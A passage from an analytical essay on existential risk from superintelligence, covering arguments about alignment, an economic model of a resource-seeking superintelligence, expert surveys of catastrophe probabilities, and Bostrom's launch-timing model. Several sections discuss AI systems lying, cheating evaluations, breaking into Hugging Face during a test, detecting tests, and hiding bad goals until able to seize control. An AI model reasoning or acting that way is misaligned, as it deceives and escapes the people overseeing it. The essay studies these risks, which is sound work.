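The two sides also disagree about how strongly an AI system's friendly behaviour suggests good intentions. Yudkowsky and Soares consider it weak evidence, because developers trained the systems until they behaved that way. Barnett and colleagues answer that the same reasoning would justify suspecting anyone. A coworker who brings cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, they argue, but nobody should believe it without specific evidence.

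Suppose a friendly system would behave well in training 95% of the time, and a system with dangerous hidden goals 90% of the time. After seeing good behaviour, someone who began with a 50% credence that the system was dangerous should lower it only to about 49%, and someone who began at 1% should stay close to 1%. Yudkowsky and Soares are therefore right that good behaviour in training changes little, and Barnett and colleagues are right that it gives no reason to become suspicious.

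The disagreement is therefore mainly about what to believe before seeing the behaviour. People trust coworkers because they have long experience with humans. They have no such experience with superintelligence, so the comparison with cookies justifies neither a credence as low as 1% nor a very high one.

Yudkowsky's record of predictions is mixed. Aaronson recalls that around 2008 he and most of his colleagues considered Yudkowsky's warnings comically premature. AI systems have since lied to people to achieve a goal and cheated on their own evaluations, as Yudkowsky had warned. Barnett and colleagues point out that Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee language models, or how easily developers would get such capable systems to behave in a friendly way. Aaronson thinks the evidence should move people towards Yudkowsky's view, although he is much less confident of doom than Yudkowsky is.

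### Do developers get what they train for?

Barnett and colleagues think evolution is a poor analogy for AI training. Natural selection can change only the genome, which contains none of what an animal learns during its life. Gradient descent adjusts every part of the network that determines behaviour, so it is more like learning in a human brain. A child who grows up where everyone considers lending at interest immoral will very probably think so too. They conclude that training usually produces the intended values.

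This weakens the evolutionary argument, but developers can control every number in a network without knowing what the numbers mean. They still choose the changes by looking at the system's output. The child also starts with a human brain and human emotions, which may be why moral lessons have such predictable effects. An AI that has learned from human writing has picked up some of what people say about morality, but it may lack whatever makes them care about it.

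Goertzel offers another reason to expect decent values. He thinks intelligence and compassion tend to develop together, though he accepts that a highly intelligent mind could in theory have terrible goals. Mammals are generally more intelligent than reptiles and show more warmth, and humans extend compassion more widely than most other mammals. But mammals also care for their young, and many live in groups, so their compassion may come from this way of life rather than from intelligence. A machine could become intelligent without raising young or living in a group. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that a system might understand what is right and still not act on it.

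A system might also end up with values that are mostly good. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, warns against assuming that an AI is 95% nice, and will leave people a fair share of the future, because it acts nicely 95% of the time. It might act nicely for reasons that no longer apply once it has more power. This is a good reason not to treat behaviour as a direct measure of values. To show that disaster is likely, Yudkowsky and Soares would also need evidence that such reasons are more common than real concern for people.

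### Would people have a second try?

People made cars and aeroplanes safer by using them, seeing what went wrong and improving the next version. Barnett and colleagues expect the same with AI. They see no sharp boundary between systems too weak to resist their makers and systems strong enough to kill everyone. Microsoft would be hard to shut down, for instance, but it could not take over the world. AI systems will probably spend time in a similar position, and developers can correct their faults during that time. Barnett and colleagues add that OpenAI's models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5, even though nobody had found a complete solution to alignment.

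Yudkowsky and Soares respond by comparing AI to dragons. They argue that unfriendly dragons would roast their owners once fully grown, no matter how fast they grew. Barnett and colleagues object that dragons do not exist, so nobody knows whether slower growth would make them easier to tame.

While an AI system is weak, an open attempt to seize control would fail, and its developers would retrain it or shut it down. A system with bad goals and good judgement would therefore behave well until it could succeed. Its incentives would change at that point even if progress were slow, so the danger can arise without a sudden jump in capability.

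Slow progress would probably also produce systems with bad goals and poor judgement. Their failed attempts to pursue those goals would warn people. The warning would help if developers responded by removing the bad goals, but they might only train later systems not to reveal them.

### Would a superintelligence have a use for people?

Even a misaligned system might find people useful. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, Thompson (2026) models a superintelligence that wants resources, gives no weight to human welfare and is much stronger than people. Thompson argues that it would usually not take everything.

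Thompson first assumes that governments can punish theft, for example by cutting off electricity. If the punishment is credible, even a misaligned system will trade rather than steal. Thompson then assumes that no government can punish the system but that people can move to territory controlled by a rival superintelligence. The system still has a reason to take less, because otherwise the producers it takes from will leave.

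In a bleaker case, people cannot leave either. The superintelligence can seize everything, or it can impose a tax that leaves people able and willing to keep working. Let S be what it gains in the year it seizes everything, s what it can take in each later year, and T the yearly tax. Let δ be how much it values next year's gain compared with this year's, from 0 to 1. Taxing is at least as good as seizing if:

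**δ × (S − s) ≥ S − T**

Suppose seizure yields 100 in the first year and 10 in each later year, while a tax yields 40 every year. Taxing is better if the discount factor δ is above 60/90, or about 0.67. If δ is 0.9, the tax is worth 400 in total and seizure only 190. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, since it can keep backups and has no natural lifespan. Training AI systems to care only about the short term, which some researchers propose as a safety measure, could therefore make a powerful system more destructive.

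In the last case, the superintelligence has only one opportunity to take anything. People can then produce just enough to live on and refuse to produce more unless it pays in advance. It pays if it is patient enough and otherwise ignores them. In Thompson's model, the worst outcome occurs only if the superintelligence is impatient and people can neither punish nor escape it.

All of this assumes that human work remains worth more to the superintelligence than whatever it could do with the resources people use. Thompson defends the assumption with comparative advantage, the economic principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything.

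*Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* gives the example of a person who needs 10,000 joules to make either a hamburger or a cat video, and an AI that needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. If the person makes a video and trades it for two hamburgers, the person saves 10,000 joules and the AI saves 10.

But the AI could instead take the person's 10,000 joules and use them to make 500 videos. *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* makes this objection using horses as an example. Comparative advantage did not protect horses when their work became worth less than their feed or the land they lived on, and owners sent some to glue factories.

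The same problem appears in Thompson's model if machines can replace people. Suppose the superintelligence seizes everything and installs machines that yield 60 a year. It gets 100 at once and 60 in every later year, so a tax of 40 is worse for the superintelligence however patient it is. Thompson's result is valuable while machines still need human workers, but it offers little protection once they don't.

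Thompson suggests that people might bribe a self-sufficient superintelligence to limit the harm it causes, but they would need something that it wanted and could not take. *But why would the AI kill us?* notes that horses survive because some people enjoy having them around, and a superintelligence might likewise protect people out of affection. Developers would have to make it care about people, though, and they have not solved that problem.

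Human survival would not make the average outcome good either. Thompson applies the same reasoning to slavery, arguing that a patient owner would feed, educate and give medical care to human workers if this increased their output. People would then be alive but permanently powerless, which Sienicki and Sienicki count as an existential catastrophe.

### Harm without misalignment

A superintelligence that did exactly what its owners wanted could still make the world worse. Nielsen gives the example of an obedient system in the hands of a doomsday cult. In 2010, Goertzel worried more about malicious people using early AGI for massive destruction than about hard takeoffs.

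War is another danger. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that governments racing for an advantage may hand more military decisions to machines, leaving less time to think in a crisis. Governments cannot measure a rival's AI as easily as they can count its missiles and aircraft, so both sides might expect to win a war. A country might also attack because it feared, rightly or wrongly, that a rival would soon be able to destroy its nuclear weapons.

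The paper also gives reasons for doubt. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and nuclear powers have good reason not to attack each other over a computer project. AGI might also help countries monitor arms agreements and avoid misunderstandings. So AGI could make peace more or less likely, although a hostile race makes the benefits harder to obtain.

A government or company might instead use superintelligence to take permanent control. In *Liberty by Design*, Fisher argues that new laws could not restrain a government with superintelligence unless oversight and enforcement also improved. Rulers have so far needed soldiers, officials and taxpayers, who can refuse to cooperate. If machines can do all the work of these people, a ruler, like Thompson's superintelligence, no longer needs to leave people with some power and wealth. Goertzel fears that alarm about AGI could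 help a small elite gain control by encouraging rules that only a few organisations can meet.

Separate risks can add up even if each is fairly small. Suppose superintelligence brings a 5% chance of catastrophe from misalignment, 5% from war and 5% from permanent tyranny, all independent. The chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. That is roughly the limit in the earlier example where the background risk was 0.2% a year. But only the additional risk should count, because war and tyranny could also happen without superintelligence.

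*Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (Klotz, 2026) argues that general intelligence may be the only survival strategy in nature that creates existential threats to the species that has it, so even a well-aligned AGI would carry this risk. Horseshoe crabs have lasted more than 450 million years without general intelligence, while humans can already endanger their own survival after about 300,000 years.

Humans are only one example, though, and people value other things besides survival. Humans already have general intelligence, so the danger exists even without AGI. Klotz's argument therefore counts against AGI only if adding machine intelligence increases the danger more than it helps people control it.

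### The evidence from 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026).

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites the reports on this attack as evidence that AI systems already knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward. The reports support the claim that training can produce behaviour its designers do not want, but they don't show that the agents had a lasting goal of their own, let alone one that would require killing people.

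Developers can learn from an attack like this one and correct their mistakes as long as the damage is limited. They might not get that chance if a much more capable system could act for several days before anyone identified it.

Good behaviour in present systems is also hard to interpret. A system may cause little harm because it has good goals or because it is too weak to do much damage. Only good goals would still protect people if the system became superhuman.

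Tests of present systems can reveal bad behaviour and show whether a particular correction works, but they are less useful for proving that good behaviour will last. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, the most advanced systems can often tell when they are being tested, and sometimes change their behaviour as a result. Developers also cannot safely test what a system would do if it had a real chance of taking over.

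Using AI to do some of the alignment research could help safety work keep up as systems improve. Researchers can trust the results where they can check them, for example by repeating an experiment on a weak model. But there may be no experiment that can test how a superhuman system will behave once nobody can stop it. Researchers would then have to rely partly on the judgement and honesty of the AI that did the research.

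## What probabilities do experts give, and do they yield an average?

Several groups have asked AI researchers how likely they think different outcomes are. The most useful surveys cover both good and bad outcomes.

### Dividing 100% among five outcomes

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a poll from 2012 and 2013. Respondents were told to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" will exist at some point, meaning a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. They then divided 100% probability among five long-run effects on humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad, the last explained as "existential catastrophe".

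AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has asked authors at leading AI conferences almost the same question since 2016. AI Impacts uses a more demanding definition, which requires unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Its question also gives "rapid growth in human flourishing" as an example of extremely good and "human extinction" as an example of extremely bad. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023) gives the full distribution of answers for 2022. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports a much larger survey from October 2023 and summarises one that Baobao Zhang and colleagues ran in 2019.

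| Survey | Took part | Response rate | Extremely good | On balance good | Neutral | On balance bad | Extremely bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 (means) | 170 | 31% | 24% | 28% | 17% | 13% | 18% |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 (medians) | 524 | 20% | 20% | 27% | 16% | 10% | 2% |
| AI Impacts, 2022 (means) | 738 | 17% | 24% | 26% | 18% | 17% | 14% |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 (medians of academics) | 2,778 in all | 15% | 10% | 25% | 20% | 15% | 5% |

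The means add up to 100%, apart from rounding. The medians add up to only 75%, because the middle answer for each outcome can come from a different person. An average based on the medians would leave out a quarter of the probability.

Of the researchers surveyed in 2023, 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Among these optimists, 48% still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, and 59% of the pessimists gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good ones. Much of the uncertainty therefore comes from researchers being unsure themselves, and only some of it from disagreement between them.

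Experts' median probability of extremely bad outcomes was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The mean was higher because a minority gave very high figures. It fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023. The median for extremely good outcomes fell from 20% in 2016 to 10% in 2022.

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports the next survey in the series. AI Impacts ran it in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026, according to *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, an article on the Czech technology site Smartmania. About a tenth of those contacted replied. The 1,489 people who answered a question about human extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment gave a mean probability of 18% and a median of 10%.

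The 5% median of 2023 comes from the question with five outcomes, so the apparent sharp rise since then may partly reflect the different question. Grace and colleagues also asked directly about extinction in 2023, and the medians were already 5% or 10%, depending on the wording.

Leaders in AI safety give higher figures. In February 2026, 59 people due to attend a summit on existential risk estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Their estimates ranged from 5% to 95%, with a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. Most people at such a summit work on these risks because they already consider them serious, so the figures are weak evidence of what AI researchers in general think. Respondents also understood disempowerment differently. One put extinction below 10% and thought a future in which humans had lost power might not be bad. The question did not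 cover good outcomes, so the answers are not enough to calculate an average across good and bad outcomes.

### From probabilities to an average

Grace and colleagues show most of the 2023 means only as bars on a chart, so the 2022 distribution is easier to use. Let an extremely good outcome be worth +100, a good one +10, a neutral one 0 and a bad one −10. Together these contribute:

**0.24 × 100 + 0.26 × 10 + 0.18 × 0 − 0.17 × 10 = 24.9**

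The researchers gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of 14%, and the other outcomes contribute +24.9 to the average. The average is negative if extremely bad outcomes are worth less than −24.9 / 0.14, or about −178. At −100 the average is 24.9 − 14 = +10.9, and at −300 it is 24.9 − 42 = −17.1. The same answers can therefore give a positive or negative average, depending on the value assigned to extremely bad outcomes.

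The limit of −178 is easier to judge if the extremely bad outcome is extinction. The values measure changes from a future without machine intelligence, so extinction means losing the whole value of that future. The average is then positive only if an extremely good outcome would add more than 100/178, or about 56%, to that value. The average is +10.9 if an extremely good outcome would double the value, but −31.1 if it would add only a quarter, because extinction then counts as −400.

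The share of optimists doesn't determine whether the average is positive or negative either. A respondent who gives 70% to a good outcome, 25% to a neutral one and 5% to an extremely bad one would count among the 68% in Grace and colleagues' survey who find good outcomes more likely than bad ones. But if those outcomes are worth 10, 0 and −178, this respondent's average is 7 − 8.9 = −1.9.

Some respondents' own probabilities can also imply the opposite conclusion from the group's average. In 2022, 9% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of at least 50%. If an extremely bad outcome is valued at −178, the group's average is zero, but the average for each of these respondents is −39 or lower, even if they put all their remaining probability on an extremely good outcome (+100).

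The survey question differs in two other ways from the one needed to estimate the average effect of superintelligence. It specifies no baseline, so one respondent may have compared the future with today and another with a world that never builds such machines. It also covers machines that may be only slightly better than people. In 2023 the median respondent gave a 60% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions within 30 years of reaching high-level machine intelligence. Respondents asked only about superintelligence would probably assign higher probabilities to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes.

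Surveys can also let respondents judge probabilities by their own values. *Safety Takes a Back Seat* reports a survey of national security professionals by the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. Of those who answered, 61% thought the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe had reached or passed the level at which they would reconsider pushing for American leadership in AI. But they were judging an American policy, and a person could oppose that policy while still expecting superintelligence to do more good than harm.

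### Experts and superforecasters

Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record of predicting events. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 88 of them, along with 74 experts on various risks, how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. Grace and colleagues give the medians:

| Group | Median probability |
|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% |
| Experts on nuclear and biological risks | 2% |
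| Experts on AI | 3% |
| Experts on existential risk in general | 4.75% |

The AI experts' figure is about eight times the superforecasters'. If both groups expected the same benefits, extinction would have to be about eight times as bad to cancel those benefits under the superforecasters' figure as under the experts'. The groups were small, though, and the 95% confidence interval for the AI experts' median runs from 0.49% to 10%.

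Newer forecasts count against one possible explanation, that superforecasters expect AI to improve more slowly. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) compares predictions of when an AI model will succeed at 80% of software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median superforecaster expected this by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2037. These forecasts don't show what each group expected in 2022, and they cover only software. People who expect faster progress may still give a lower probability of extinction if they doubt that a very capable machine could or would kill everyone.

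Skeptics often point to physical obstacles. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project finds it easy to imagine a smarter AI tricking a person into building and releasing a deadly virus. Eric Xing, a Carnegie Mellon computer scientist with a doctorate in microbiology, answers that one step in the wrong order or at the wrong temperature would probably ruin the work. Even if the two agreed completely about next year's software, they could still give very different probabilities of extinction.

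In 2023, respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave a median of 9% on the direct questions about extinction, against 5% for those who had thought about it little. This could mean that thinking about the subject makes people more worried, or that people who are already worried spend more time on it.

A stronger result in the same paper is hard to accept. One table shows that 71% of those who had thought a lot about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave extremely bad outcomes a probability above 10%. Another table gives a median of 5% for people who had thought more. The two figures cannot both be right if they describe the same people, because a median of 5% means at least half the group gave 5% or less.

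### Does the wording decide the answer?

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI research, refused to answer Müller and Bostrom's questionnaire. He told them that even writing it was biased and a waste of time, because he thought any discussion of imminent superintelligence was misguided.

Müller and Bostrom asked respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist. This is reasonable in a question about consequences, since a person can think a war unlikely and still predict who would win it. But someone who finds the idea confused cannot sensibly answer, so the results leave out people like Dreyfus. The list of five outcomes may also lead respondents to give each a few percent, including extinction.

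A question's wording can enormously affect people's estimates. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment by the Forecasting Research Institute in which college graduates estimated the existential risk from AI. Those who first saw the odds of some other rare events gave answers nearly a million times lower. Dividing 5% by a million, for example, gives 0.000005%.

Experts may be less easily swayed because they know the subject and work with numbers. AI Impacts' *FAQ* adds that four differently worded questions got similar answers in 2023, with medians of 5% for three and 10% for the fourth. This is good evidence that small changes in wording matter little, but weaker evidence against the effect in the experiment, because all four questions asked for a percentage in much the same way.

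The same researchers' predicted dates were sensitive to wording. They gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but they gave the same chance for every occupation only by 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close together.

Readers can also mistake what respondents were predicting. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of experts called LEAP and asked its members what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario. The average answer was 23%. The institute first reported this as the probability of the scenario, and a commenter on its *Introducing LEAP, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* thanked it for correcting the report after criticism. The two figures can differ widely, because an expert could feel sure that 23% of the panel will choose the rapid scenario while also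 feeling sure that those members will be wrong.

Experts can likewise give the same probability for very different events. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* (2026) reports that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton gives a 10% chance that AI could kill all humans, potentially within a decade. It also reports an MIT AI Risk Initiative study in which more than 270 experts gave a 10% chance of "catastrophic harm" within five years if developers and governments add no further safeguards. The study defines such harm as more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses, so an AI-caused financial crash could qualify without killing anyone.

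Surveys even differ in the kind of AI they cover. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, defines AGI as AI that does better scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Müller and Bostrom used the ability to do most human jobs, and a machine could meet Field's definition without meeting theirs.

### Who answers?

In 2023, 85% of the people Grace and colleagues contacted did not take part. Those who did gave extremely bad outcomes an average probability of 9%. If the non-respondents would have given an average of 2%, the mean for everyone contacted would be 0.15 × 9 + 0.85 × 2, or about 3%. The mean would be above 9% if non-respondents were more worried than respondents.

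To limit this problem, the team paid participants 50 dollars, described the topic vaguely as the future of AI progress, and used public information to compare 369 people who had answered with 589 who had not. Industry researchers, women and highly cited authors were less likely to answer. But most of these traits were not significantly linked to views about outcomes, so correcting for them would change little. Only about 10% of respondents had thought "a great deal" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, which suggests that campaigners did not dominate the survey. The comparison with people who had not answered could not detect differences in opinion between people with similar careers.

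Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 non-respondents for their views by personal email, and three answered. That is far too few to show whether non-respondents were more hopeful or more worried than respondents, and Müller and Bostrom compared only the two groups' predictions of when such machines would arrive.

### Who gets asked?

The 170 answers Müller and Bostrom collected came from four groups, whose views differed considerably. The last column below shows the value an extremely bad outcome would need to have for each group's average to be zero, with the other outcomes valued as before.

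| Group | Response rate | Extremely good | Extremely bad | Break-even value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 49% | 17% | 18% | −98 |
| Conferences on AGI | 65% | 28% | 24% | −122 |
| The 100 most cited AI authors | 29% | 20% | 8% | −284 |
| Greek association of AI researchers | 10% | 31% | 6% | −545 |

If the worst outcome is worth −200, the average is negative for the two conference groups and positive for the other two. People at the AGI conferences, most of whom did technical work and wanted the field to pursue general AI, gave the highest probability of catastrophe. They also gave 72 of the answers, which raises the overall mean for extremely bad outcomes. If each group counted equally, that mean would fall from 18% to 14%.

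A survey limited to AI researchers may lean towards optimism, because people who expect a technology to go well are more likely to make a career of it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns of a similar bias towards optimists about the field's potential. Such a bias could make researchers too confident about how soon AGI will arrive and how much good it will do.

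Public statements by individual researchers can lean the other way. In 2026, the non-profit Palisade Research released interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. Smartmania reports that Geoffrey Irving put the chance of human extinction at about half, and Neel Nanda put it at 10% or more. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and admits that they are not representative. Safety staff are overrepresented, and people with a warning to give were more likely to agree to an interview.

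Researchers may also have become more cautious. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favour slowing or stopping frontier AI development. In a 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, 35% of respondents said somewhat or much slower progress would make them most optimistic, while 39% preferred faster progress. The surveys used different questions and samples, so changed opinions may explain only part of the gap. Someone could also favour a slowdown, or sign the Future of Life Institute's statement, whether they expect superhuman AGI to do more good or more harm on average.

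### Does building AI help people predict its effects?

AI researchers know how the systems work and where progress has been difficult. But the effects of superintelligence also depend on governments, markets and wars, and AI researchers have no special knowledge of these. Grace and colleagues say that their respondents are experts in AI, not in forecasting.

Their record on AI itself is uneven. Respondents to a 2023 survey expected AI to write a bestselling novel 20 years before it could produce publishable mathematical theorems or solve a long-standing problem in mathematics. OpenAI's mathematical manuscripts of October 2026 already cast doubt on that order. Experts still disagreed widely about mathematics in 2025, when, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a quarter of them gave an 81% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems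 by 2040 and another quarter gave only 30%.

These errors show that AI researchers can misjudge the order and speed of progress in their own field. We can't tell from them whether the researchers' probabilities of catastrophe are too high or too low, because faster progress could bring both cures and dangers sooner.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, makes a more basic objection. She told Scripps News that scientific claims must be open to disproof, and she thinks predictions of doom are not. Nobody would be left to confirm a forecast of extinction if it came true, and survival would not disprove a forecast of 10%. A failure to flourish would not disprove a 10% chance of extraordinary flourishing either, so if the objection rules out pessimistic averages, it also rules out optimistic ones.

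Forecasters can still test the predictions that lead up to such an outcome. *Bloomberg*, Insider.gr's Greek report of a Bloomberg article, describes how the Forecasting Research Institute collects specific, measurable predictions about AI and checks their accuracy over time. These checks can show who understands the pace of progress, but they are weaker evidence of who is right about extinction, because a person could predict every benchmark correctly and still be wrong about what a superintelligence would do.

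In another defence, Grace and colleagues argue that the average of many poor guesses can be quite accurate. This holds when the errors are independent. If each of the 2,704 people who answered the question about outcomes in 2023 had an independent error of about 20 percentage points, the error in their mean would be only about 0.4 points. But AI researchers read the same papers, work for similar employers and share many assumptions, so some of their errors are probably in the same direction. A larger sample would not remove these shared errors. An error of five points, the gap between the 2022 and 2023 means for extremely bad outcomes, would substantially change the break-even value in the worked example. If the right figure were 9% instead of 14%, and the other outcomes still contributed 24.9, the break-even value would move from −178 to −277. At 19% it would be −131.

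## How much risk would the benefits justify for people alive today?

In AI Impacts' latest survey, AI researchers gave human extinction or permanent disempowerment a mean probability of 18%. Whether that risk is worth taking depends on what people would gain if superintelligence went well. A philosopher and an economist have calculated the highest risk worth taking, and their answers range from under 2% to over 97%. Their answers vary mainly with how much longer they expect people to live and how much they think extra years or income are worth to someone who already has plenty.

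On a person-affecting view, an outcome is good or bad because of how it affects people who already exist. Extinction would be terrible because it would kill billions of people, but not because it would prevent future generations from being born. Bostrom takes this view in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He also leaves out considerations he calls "arcane", such as aliens, digital minds and the possibility that people live in a simulation.

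### Launching now or never

Bostrom's simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Global life expectancy at birth is about 73 years and the median age is a little over 30, so he assumes that people have 40 years left on average. He also assumes that if the launch succeeds, medicine will keep everyone as healthy as 20-year-olds in rich countries, about 0.07% of whom die each year. If the death rate stayed that low, people would live another 1,400 years on average, because 1/0.0007 is roughly 1,400.

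Let x be the probability that the launch immediately kills everyone. Launching then raises life expectancy if:

**(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40**

Dividing both sides by 1,400 shows that 1 − x must be above 0.029, so x must be below about 97%. For example, if there were a 90% chance that everybody died at once, average remaining life would still be 0.1 × 1,400 = 140 years, more than three times what people have now.

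The general version of the model also allows life to become better or worse. It uses four quantities:

- m0 is the yearly death rate without superintelligence.
- m1 is the yearly death rate after a successful launch.
- q0 is the quality of a year of life without superintelligence.
- q1 is the quality of a year of life after a successful launch.

With a constant death rate m, people live another 1/m years on average, so a life of quality q is worth q/m. Launching is better if (1 − x) × q1/m1 is greater than q0/m0, which means:

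**x < 1 − (q0 × m1) / (q1 × m0)**

For someone with 40 years left, m0 is 1/40. Bostrom also considers a successful launch that adds only 20 years, perhaps because ageing proves too hard to treat. Then m1 is 1/60, and if quality of life stays the same, the threshold is 1 − 40/60, or about 33%. The table gives the threshold for several lengths and qualities of life.

| Average years left after a successful launch | Same quality of life | Life twice as good |
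|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0% | 50% |
| 60 | 33% | 67% |
| 100 | 60% | 80% |
| 1,400 | 97.1% | 98.6% |

Doubling the quality of life makes a large difference when people gain 20 years, but hardly any when they gain 1,360.

The 97% threshold depends heavily on the assumption that superintelligence would give people extremely long lives. Suppose a successful launch has a 10% chance of giving people 1,400 years and otherwise gives them 60. They would then have 194 years left on average, and the threshold would be 79%. If the chance of 1,400 years were 1%, the threshold would be about 46%.

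The highest acceptable risk also falls if medicine could give people long lives without superintelligence. If people had a 50% chance of living another 1,400 years that way and otherwise had 40 years left, they would have 720 years left on average without a launch. The highest acceptable risk would then be 1 − 720/1,400, or about 49%. Critics have objected that Bostrom assigns no probability to such a breakthrough in his main analysis. But he examines what would happen if death rates fell before a launch, and he agrees that progress against ageing would give people a reason to wait longer.

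The model also assumes that people want to maximise the average length of their lives. Russian roulette, the comparison Bostrom rejects, is a useful test. A six-chambered revolver with one bullet kills the player one time in six. Someone with 40 years left would break even by playing if survivors had 48 years left instead, because 5/6 × 48 = 40. If survivors had 49 years left, playing would be the better choice under the model. Few people would agree, so the model needs some way to represent caution.

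### When additional years are worth less

Utility curvature is how quickly the value of each additional unit of a good falls as a person gets more of it. Ten more years may matter much more to someone who would otherwise live for 30 years than to someone who would otherwise live for 1,390. Bostrom thinks few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately, and that many would still refuse if winning also brought them $10,000.

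He represents this with a standard formula called constant relative risk aversion. The utility u of a life of L years is:

**u(L) = L^(1 − γ) / (1 − γ)**

Gamma (γ) is the curvature. At γ = 0, every year counts equally. As γ rises, later years count for less and people become more cautious. "Constant" means that a gamble over a given percentage of someone's remaining life is equally attractive whether they have 10 years left or 1,000.

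Studies in health economics suggest values of γ between about 0.15 and 0.35 for length of life, and Bostrom mostly uses 0.26. A life of 1,400 years is then worth 35 to the power of 0.74, or about 14 times as much as a life of 40 years, instead of 35 times. If both lifespans are certain, the threshold falls from 97% to 1 − 1/14, or about 93%. Bostrom doesn't give this figure, which comes from using a γ of 0.26 in his simplest model. With a γ of 0.35, the threshold would be about 90%.

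A curvature of 0.26 may still understate people's caution. It implies that doubling the years a person has left makes them 1.67 times as valuable, so the person should accept up to a 40% risk of immediate death in exchange. A 40-year-old who expects to live to 80 and would refuse that risk for the chance to live to 120 is more cautious than Bostrom assumes. People's choices about ordinary lifespans may also not reveal how they value the difference between 400 and 1,400 years.

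The formula can't represent every kind of caution. γ would have to be about 0.97 to bring the threshold for a 1,400-year life down to 10%. If γ is 1 or more, immediate death has a utility of minus infinity, so the formula implies that nobody should accept any risk of it for any benefit. People do accept such risks, for example when they cross a road to buy ice cream, so a γ of 1 or more can't describe them.

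Impatience affects this comparison much more than curvature does. In his later calculations, Bostrom often assumes that people care 3% less about a benefit for each year they wait for it. This discount rate has the same effect as adding 3 percentage points to the yearly death rate. A life with 40 expected years left is then worth 1/(0.025 + 0.03), or about 18 years at today's value, and one with 1,400 is worth 1/(0.0007 + 0.03), or about 33. The longer life is worth less than twice as much, so the threshold falls to 44%.

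The table applies these assumptions to the choice between launching now and never launching. Bostrom supplies the assumptions, but the 97% is the only one of these results he publishes.

| Assumptions | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|
| 1,400 years, all counted equally | 97% |
| 1,400 years, curvature of 0.26 | 93% |
| 1,400 years, 3% discount rate | 44% |
| 1,400 years, 3% discount rate, life twice as good | 72% |
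| 1,400 years, 3% discount rate, life twice as good, curvature of 0.26 | 61% |
| 60 years, 3% discount rate | 15% |

Anyone who relies on the 97% figure has to care about their life centuries from now as much as about next year. Someone can reasonably do that and reject the discount rate, since a year of life at age 300 might be as enjoyable as one at 50.

### The old, the sick and the poor

Remaining life expectancy averages 40 years but varies widely between people. If a successful launch would add 20 years to everyone's life, someone with 5 years left should accept a risk of up to 1 − 5/25, or 80%. Someone with 60 years left should accept only 1 − 60/80, or 25%. At a risk of 50%, the launch would increase the older person's life expectancy from 5 years to 12.5 and reduce the younger person's from 60 to 40.

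Sick people also have fewer years to lose, and those years may be painful. Poor people have more to gain from a world of abundance. Bostrom concludes that, all else being equal, people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should prefer an earlier launch than people who are comfortable and secure. Poor countries have younger populations, but he argues that people in rich countries still have more years left on average because they live longer.

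These differences matter even more to prioritarians, who think a benefit counts for more when it goes to someone worse off. A prioritarian would rather help a poor person than a rich one even if both would gain equally from the same help. This differs from utility curvature, which concerns only how much each person would gain.

In the example above, launching at a 50% risk adds 7.5 years to the older person's life on average and takes 20 from the younger person's. If there are equal numbers of older and younger people, they lose more years in total than they gain. A prioritarian who considers the older person worse off might still favour launching, but only if they count each year the older person gains as worth at least 2.7 of the years the younger person loses.

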